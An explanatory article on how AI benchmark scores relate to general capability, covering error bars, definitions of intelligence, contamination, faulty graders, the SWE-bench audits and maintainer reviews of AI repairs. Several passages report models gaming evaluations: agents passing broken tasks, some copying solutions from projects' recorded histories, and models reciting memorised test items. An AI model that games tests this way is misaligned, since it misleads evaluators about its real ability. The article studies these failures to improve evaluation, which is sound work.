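# Fixed benchmarks, general capability and the cost of realistic AI evaluation

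## What does a score on a fixed test set measure?

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks are fixed test sets, which means that the tasks stay the same from one evaluation to the next. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that the format has driven so much progress because anyone can reproduce the result, every system takes the same test, another run costs little, and the method suits a very wide range of tasks. Developers now announce new models with tables of benchmark scores. Regulators use benchmarks too. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for sorting models by systemic risk.

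People who read these tables often want to know how capable the system is in general, which the tables don't show directly. General capability is the ability to succeed across a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Whether a test score is evidence of this ability depends on what happens during the test, what conclusions the score's calculation can support, and what "general" means.

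### One question and one repair job

MGSM is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages. A made-up problem in its style is "A shop packs pencils in boxes of 12. Maria buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?" The tester sends the problem to a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model writes out some working and ends with a number, and a grader decides whether to accept the answer. Here the grader can be a few lines of code that look for 69. For other tasks, it may be a second language model or a person. Graders make mistakes. For example, a script that looks only for the digits would reject "sixty-nine".

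Other benchmarks test agents, AI models that use tools over many steps to complete a task. SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The agent receives a copy of a software project from before its maintainers fixed a bug, along with the written bug report, and has to change the code to fix it. A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. The environment is the computer, the project's files and anything else the agent has to deal with. An agent might search for the faulty function, edit it, run the program and try again if it crashes, perhaps for dozens of steps. The grader then runs the project's own tests, including some that failed before the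 human repair and passed after it. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

The score on an agent benchmark measures a model and its scaffold together, so a better scaffold can raise the score without any change to the model. The same agent may also succeed in one run and fail in the next, because models usually generate text partly at random.

### The score as an estimate

If the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is the average of those marks, and 400 successes on 500 tasks make 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes to think of the tasks as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. The average then estimates the system's success rate on that whole population, and ordinary statistics gives the likely error. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, the standard error is

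SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score and n the number of tasks. With p = 0.8 and n = 500 this comes to √(0.16 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, about 3.5 points, so the estimate runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of SWE-bench, has 500 tasks. Suppose one agent scores 80% on them and another scores 83%. If we treat the two results as independent, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.8 points, so chance could easily produce it. Miller recommends comparing systems task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both and part of the noise then cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin falls to about 3.4 points, which is still larger than the difference.

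Some of the noise in a score comes from random variation between attempts at the same task, and some from which tasks happen to be in the set. Repeating each task reduces only the first kind. In Miller's worked example, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between zero and one, two attempts per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts cuts it by more than two thirds, and reducing it further requires more tasks.

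The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws, which is often false. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several answers wrong together. Miller computed the error on results from models made by Anthropic, where he works, and got 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. For MGSM, whose 2,500 items are translations of 250 problems, the true error was nearly double the simple one. SWE-bench draws its tasks from a dozen Python projects, so its 3.5-point margin is probably too narrow too. If the true error exceeded the simple one by the same ratio as on DROP, the margin would be closer to 11 points.

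The confidence interval around a score on 500 tasks reflects only sampling error, meaning how much the score would move if someone drew another 500 tasks in the same way. It does not cover tasks of another kind. An agent that repairs 80% of a set of Python bugs might do much better or much worse at designing a database, and adding more Python bugs would never reveal which. The interval also assumes that the tasks were drawn from a larger population, which Miller calls hypothetical. SWE-bench is not a random sample of all software work. Its tasks are repairs from popular open-source projects that came with usable tests, so the population is at best other repairs like these. Even generalizing to those repairs fails under contamination, where the system's training data includes test tasks or close copies of them.

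### Three accounts of general capability

Generalizing from "repairs like these" to general capability requires some idea of the broader population of tasks, and there is no agreed account of it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a collection of about 70 definitions of intelligence and doubts that more effort would produce a universal one. Three accounts deserve detailed discussion because each would require a very different test.

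Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced the many informal definitions to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then made that exact. An environment, for them, is anything that takes in an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins a good agent notices the bias after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game, test or problem fits the same mould. The universal intelligence of an agent π is its expected success in every environment μ that a computer could simulate, added up with weights:

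Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting by appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, and the weighting favours agents that do so. The measure ranks agents sensibly in easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has an excellent V for chess but a very low one elsewhere, so it ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

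A test on this account would run the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and weight the results by complexity. Nobody can do this exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested substitutes for K that also count running time, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype but conceded that a practical test was "not straightforward". The choice of weights is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights strongly affect the score, because ten extra bits of description divide an environment's weight by 1,024. A hospital ward takes far more bits to describe than a coin game, so an agent that was useless on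 every ward would directly lose almost none of its score.

Chollet objects to adding up task performance at all. He argues that developers can produce skill at any given task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, so the resulting score doesn't show how well the system handles anything new. People find this hard to see because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have applied that ability to something else. A chess program may play well without having that ability, because the general intelligence behind it may be that of its programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it received, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

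A test of this kind needs tasks that neither the system nor its makers could prepare for, and a record of the prior knowledge and practice that went into each result. An ordinary benchmark has neither. Its score measures how much skill the system ended up with, and when a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders cannot work out how much prior knowledge and practice went into that skill. The ARC-AGI puzzles grew out of Chollet's attempt to build a better test. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large look-up table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, whereas on Chollet's definition such a table has acquired no skill.

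His critics mostly agree that learning efficiency matters, but doubt that it is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats it as one manifestation of intelligence and doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a benchmark built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for such puzzles.

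The remaining account is based on the work people do. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a similar threshold. An agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the job and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. It reaches the threshold when it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

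Of the three accounts, this is the only one under which Miller's random draw could be carried out literally. Governments keep lists of occupations, and one could in principle sample jobs from such a list, weight them by pay, and sample tasks within each. But Fletcher and Khan ask which human should set the standard, since the best person at a job, an average one and someone picked at random would set very different standards. They also observe that human competence often shows when goals conflict and information is missing, whereas benchmarks typically reward well-specified tasks. Tasks vague enough to resemble that part of work are hard to grade.

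### Construct validity

Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender, Paullada and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to benchmarks that the field treats as milestones on the way to general AI. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that promises to show everything in the whole wide world, but the rooms hold odd assortments of things and the last door, marked for everything else, leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark of general ability is similarly limited, because its makers choose a finite number of tasks, from a particular point of view and often according to what data is available, and the label "general" hides that choice. One of their examples is GLUE, a suite of nine language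 tasks that many researchers took as a measure of general language understanding, although the tasks were not derived from any theory of language understanding. They do not object to using benchmarks to compare methods on a specific, well-defined task.

In its strong form, this argument holds that no test can show generality, because a finite set of tasks can never stand for everything. It is right that a fixed test set cannot prove generality, but such a set could still provide evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate the limit on proof with random numbers. For any fixed set of randomness tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Similarly, a developer could build a system that passes any fixed set of ability tests without having the ability. Finiteness is only part of the problem, because a poll of a thousand people can describe a country of millions quite well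 if the pollster has a population to draw from and a way of drawing. The makers of a "general" benchmark lack a list of everything to draw from. Legg and Hutter do supply one, made up of all computable environments with a weight for each, and the objections to their measure concern the weights and how to compute it.

The weak form holds that the inference from score to general ability needs support from outside the score, which is much harder to dispute. Salaudeen and colleagues make it usable by distinguishing a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (accuracy on the questions in a certain algebra textbook), from a construct, which a tester cannot (mathematical reasoning). A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the tester measured, so one score can support a narrow claim without supporting a broad one.

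Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim is that a system accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects. Supporting it mainly requires checking content validity (whether the questions cover the subjects) and external validity (whether the result holds in other settings and formats). Experts wrote the questions, which helps, but some topics may be missing and nobody had compared the results with other science tests. A broader claim, that the system answers scientific questions well in general, also needs criterion validity, meaning evidence that GPQA scores predict results on an accepted outside standard, such as the examinations of real graduate programmes. The broadest claim, and a common one, is that the system can reason. That needs construct validity,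 meaning that scores should rise and fall with other measures of reasoning but not with measures of other things, such as memorised facts. Salaudeen and colleagues also consider consequences, since an employer who takes a high GPQA score for broad reasoning ability might replace staff with a system that is only good at structured multiple-choice problems.

Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test consisted of 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body and counting coins. Legg and Hutter note that it predicted children's performance at school well, so even this small set of tasks supported a fairly broad inference. AI evaluators can't assume that the same inference holds for machines. Chollet uses chess to explain why: in people, skill at one task usually comes with a general ability to learn others, but a machine may have reached the same skill by another route. Evaluators therefore need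 to compare AI systems' test scores with their later performance. Salaudeen and colleagues found, based on the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, that nobody had yet tested whether GPQA scores predict later performance on specialised assessments.

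## How can a system score well without the ability the test is meant to measure?

A system can score well on a benchmark without the ability the test is meant to measure, much as a chess program plays well by methods no person uses. Its developer may have trained it on the test questions or close imitations of them. The grader may accept bad work. Or the tasks may come from an unusually easy part of the subject because the test's makers could find tasks there cheaply.

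### Contamination

Language models learn from enormous quantities of text copied from the internet, and many benchmarks are on the internet together with their answers. A developer can therefore train on a test without meaning to. Suppose that a system has memorised 30% of a benchmark's items and would solve half of all the items unaided. It gets the memorised 30% right, plus half of the other 70%, so its score is

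0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

or 65%, when its true ability is 50%. In general, if c is the memorised share and a the true success rate, memorising adds c(1 − a) to the score. The same leak would lift a weak system from 20% to 44% but a strong one only from 90% to 93%. Error bars give no warning of this, because they cover only sampling error.

A model trained on the test questions can score well with very little of the ability the test is meant to measure. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that was trained on public test sets and scored 96.2% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The best model on the leaderboard used for comparison scored 80.9%.

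That was a deliberate demonstration, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for the same thing in models that companies have released. It covers four base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training and continue any text they receive. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, often went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers, although none of them appeared in its input. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it reproduced a misspelling ("examble") from the original. Counting only complete matches of question and reference answer, 96.3% of HumanEval had leaked into this model, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

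The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, since a model could have solved some of the leaked items anyway. In the worked example above, it would give 35% instead of the true 50%. But the recitation is about the most direct evidence of contamination available without access to the training data.

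Developers who try to keep test items out of training data don't always succeed. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. The Olmo team had used standard methods to filter out benchmark items, yet one of the training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, word for word. ZebraLogic is a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

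Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders usually have to write new test items and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a 2021 set of grade-school mathematics problems. Human writers produced new problems in the same style without help from language models, and the researchers kept 1,205 that resembled the old ones in number of steps and size of answer. The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder, so the researchers checked this with people. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones.

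Some models did up to 8% worse on the new set, and the Phi and Mistral families dropped fairly consistently. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some mathematics as well as memorising some of the test. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had also seen GSM8K but were good enough to solve the problems without having memorised them. This agrees with the formula, in which memorising adds almost nothing when a is close to 1.

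*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the rebuilding and extended it to harder mathematics. A language model turns each old problem into a template with blanks, a program that fills the blanks with valid values, and another program that computes the answer. For example, a problem in which Alice gives away 2 of her 5 apples becomes one in which somebody gives away k of n. Before using the programs, the researchers check that the original numbers produce the known answer. They then compared 16 models on the original problems and on fresh variants. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and Beyond-AIME is a harder and less widely used set.

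| Benchmark | Original problems | Fresh variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on rewritten versions of both AIME exams. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with particular problems. If rewriting alone made problems harder, scores on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too, but they did not. Scores fell twice as much on the 2024 exam, which had been in circulation longer, as on the 2025 exam. Familiarity also distorted the ranking, with GLM-4.6 falling from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

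The evidence is good but has two gaps. First, Cheng and colleagues infer familiarity from the models' behaviour, and they acknowledge that confirming contamination would require the training data. Second, their margin of error for AIME 2024 (11.4 to 17.0 points) reflects variation among the models, which all faced the same 30 problems, so a few problems whose variants happened to be harder could have lowered every model's score.

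### Training on tasks that resemble the test

Fresh items in the same style can expose memorised answers. They are much less use against a system that has practised the style.

An automatically graded benchmark needs a clear task and a grader that a computer can run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed, needs the same two things. A task specified precisely enough to grade can therefore also be used for training. A developer can produce ten thousand tasks in the test's format, with the same sort of grader, without using the test itself. The system will then have practiced the kind of task the test contains, even though it has never seen the test items.

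A system can score well by accident if its training data contains problems equivalent to those in the test. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such semantic duplicates, which are worded differently from a test item but share its logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the earlier text. They found duplicates of at least 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. Developers' usual filters look for matching strings of text, and none of the methods the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

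To test the duplicates' effect, the researchers split a benchmark in half, trained a model on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the half for which the model had seen no duplicates. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, the gain on the unseen half was still 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories barely moved, but this is weak evidence because the model scored close to chance before and after training and might not have been able to show a gain. The effect also varied between benchmarks. A more persuasive check found that training on texts similar to MuSR problems only in topic did almost nothing, so the gain came from the shared problem structure.

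Not all of this is cheating, since a student who works through past papers does learn something. Spiesberger and colleagues still call the result generalization, though a shallow kind. In Miller's terms, the score remains a fair estimate of success on the population of tasks like those in the test. But it loses most of its value as evidence about wider ability, which was Chollet's complaint about skill that developers produce with unlimited practice.

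Slightly changing familiar tasks can help show how shallow a system's skill is. DeepSWE is a coding benchmark whose makers wrote 113 tasks from scratch. Lo and Lo made MaxxBench by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. A typical change is to require lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both agents still solved most of the altered tasks, and practice may not explain the whole drop, because an extra requirement can make a task harder for anyone.

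It can be hard to tell practice from leakage from the outside. In another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, one task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. A language model judge found such hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Any harmony textbook gives standard vocal ranges, so a single case proves little, but the increase is hard to explain by general knowledge.

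### Shortcuts and faulty graders

A system can also pass without any relevant training if the test accepts something other than the intended ability. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent handles customer requests, and the grader compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. Some requests in the airline version are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent should look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the original airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024.

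Some later models also failed to beat the do-nothing agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used a different scaffold, reports scores of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 at a medium setting and 20% for o3. o3 is clearly more capable than an agent that returns empty replies, but agents that try to help can fail by changing something they shouldn't, a risk the do-nothing agent avoids. A reader who treats zero as the baseline will therefore misjudge every score on the test.

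Zhu and colleagues use this case to separate two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The airline tasks fail the first condition, while KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, fails the second. Its grader runs the agent's program and a correct program on random inputs and compares the outputs, so the result depends heavily on the inputs. For example, the function relu returns zero for every negative number, so if all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that incomplete testing inflated success rates on KernelBench by 31 points. The benchmark's makers had also left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's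 program could read them.

In SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. The effect is often smaller. In WebArena, where agents operate websites, faulty text matching raised scores by about 5 points. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

### Tasks chosen for convenience

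A score can be misleading even with a sound grader and an uncontaminated system if the tasks represent the subject badly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark makers choose their tasks. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model removed papers that were clearly off the subject, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed the remaining 522 to 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored them, and what its makers claimed based on the results.

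Readily available data supplied all the tasks in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the tasks in another 27.0%. Only 7.0% drew all their tasks at random from a defined set of possible tasks, which the error formula for a score assumes. Only 16.0% reported any margin of error or statistical test. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, and only about half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

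These percentages are approximate, since second reviewers who checked 46 of the papers agreed only moderately with the first reviewers (0.52 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, including some that developers often quote.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that school students sit without a calculator, so its questions use numbers chosen to work out neatly by hand. Reusing these questions to test a language model takes almost no effort and provides well-written problems with reliable answers, but the numbers are unusually easy to work with. Language models have more trouble with large numbers, so success on these problems would not predict success on the same mathematics with awkward numbers. The score therefore overstates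 the system's general mathematical ability, even though no questions have leaked and the grader makes no mistakes.

The same feature is another possible explanation for part of the drop that Cheng and colleagues found on AIME. A program that fills in new values may not preserve the neatness that the examiners built in, and the variants could be harder for that reason alone. This can hardly explain the whole drop, since scores on the 2025 exam from the same competition fell only half as much after edits of about the same size.

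A benchmark can be valid even if it reuses an existing source, and writing new problems does not establish what they measure. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, whose makers wrote it from scratch, to be generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they object to treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

### The case of SWE-bench

Nearly all of these faults have turned up in SWE-bench, where the agent repairs bugs in real Python projects and the grader runs the projects' own tests. The agent cannot see these tests, some of which only check that it has not broken anything else. Programmers usually wrote the tests to accompany a human repair they knew, and nobody designed them to judge every other way of fixing the bug.

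Some of SWE-bench's tests originally rejected correct repairs, so in August 2024 OpenAI released a checked subset, announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500; *RealSWE* (2026) puts the number of developers at 93. The review did not broaden the selection. *SWE-Touch* (2026) used a sample of 200 of these tasks, and 101 came from a single project, the web framework Django. It also reports that the human repairs in Verified change an average of 13.3 lines of code.

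Developers came to report SWE-bench Verified scores routinely when announcing new models. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a slower pace than before, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limitations in the models explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

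The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details the bug report never mentioned. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The human repair introduced a function with that name, but the bug report doesn't mention it, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task didn't describe. One human repair to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate bugs, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

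The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests would be concentrated, so it can't be extended directly to the other 362 tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no agent could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best system had already reached. Because the audit looked only at failures, it would also tend to miss tests that were too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in Verified with incorrect repairs. Even a correct repair may be one that the project's maintainers would reject.

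Contamination makes the unfair tests worse. An agent that has memorized the human repair can use the name the tests require, so it passes where a better programmer who hasn't seen the repair would fail. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the bug report did not call for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced a human repair from a snippet of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its repair when the prompt contained only the task's identifying number. These examples show that all three models had been trained on some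 of the tasks, but they don't show how many. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

SWE-bench Pro uses the same method with larger repairs. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, according to *TestJack* (2026). Its makers chose projects whose licences restrict reuse of the code. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

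In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then examined separately. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates the overall share at about 30%. Some of these tasks had overly strict tests, left out requirements that the tests enforced, or gave misleading instructions. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete repairs passed. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI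 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI conducted both audits. It sells models that these benchmarks rank, it chose which tasks to examine, and it used its own models to find them. A developer whose scores have levelled off has some reason to blame the test. But anyone can check the pylint and sympy examples against the public code, and the second audit led OpenAI to retract advice it had given five months earlier.

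OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Pro also imply that the best-scoring agent passed some broken tasks, though the company does not point this out. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so at least 10 of those points must have come from broken tasks. The minimum is about 8 points using the agents' lower count of broken tasks, and about 14 using the engineers' count. Some of these passes may be due to lenient tests or lucky guesses at unstated requirements. For the rest, the agent would have had to know the answer already or find it in the project's history.

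## How far do test scores differ from performance on real work?

Broken tasks explain only part of the gap between high scores and useful work. Even when a project's tests are fair and the agent has never seen the human fix, passing them shows only that the program now behaves correctly in the cases they cover. The project's maintainers also want readable code, documentation, and new tests that will catch the bug if it returns. Researchers can measure this difference by having the same work judged both by the automatic grader and by people who apply the standards of the job.

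### Code that passes its tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests that came with the human solution, and METR excluded runs in which the agent had found that solution online.

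The agent passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its attempts and found none good enough to go into the project unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one did not properly do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt usable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken the maintainers. An agent that produces nothing usable unchanged may therefore still have done a good share of the work. The estimates are rough, though, and come from METR's staff, who did not maintain either project.

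METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) was a larger study that used real maintainers instead of staff. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging means accepting it.) Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These were mixed with 47 human repairs that the projects had originally accepted, and the maintainers were not told which repairs came from an AI.

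The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human repairs. Reviewers evidently differ in taste, so expecting an agent to reach 100% would be unfair. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. Adjusted acceptance rates were still 24.2 points below the automatic scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

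METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged the work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These figures are less reliable than the 24-point gap because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate.

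The size of the gap depends on some shaky assumptions. The 68% comes from only 47 repairs, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals don't include. The agent in the example above would score 62% after adjustment if the true rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that had failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one where the tests had rejected a valid repair. OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests are more common than this, and if good repairs failed because of them, the real gap is smaller than METR's figure. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

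The maintainers objected to untidy code, repairs that broke something else, and repairs that left the bug in place. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises the code after a reviewer's comments. Clearer instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so later ones may do better. The gap is not clearly widening. Across all five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when counting only the models that were the best available when they came out.

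### Developers with and without AI

A repair that needs another half hour of work may still save its user time. To find out whether AI tools do save time, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, and a random draw then decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. There were 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Developers who could use AI mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

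S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

after allowing for differences in how hard the developers had expected the tasks to be. A value of −20% would mean that AI saved a fifth of the time.

The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their completion time by 24%. Instead, they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

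The slowdown was surprising because the best agents at the time could complete between 40% and 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Screen recordings partly explain it. With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects were also unusually hard for an assistant to help with. They averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well, including their unwritten conventions, that the AI could add little. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found large time savings, including 56% in one where people wrote a very basic web server.

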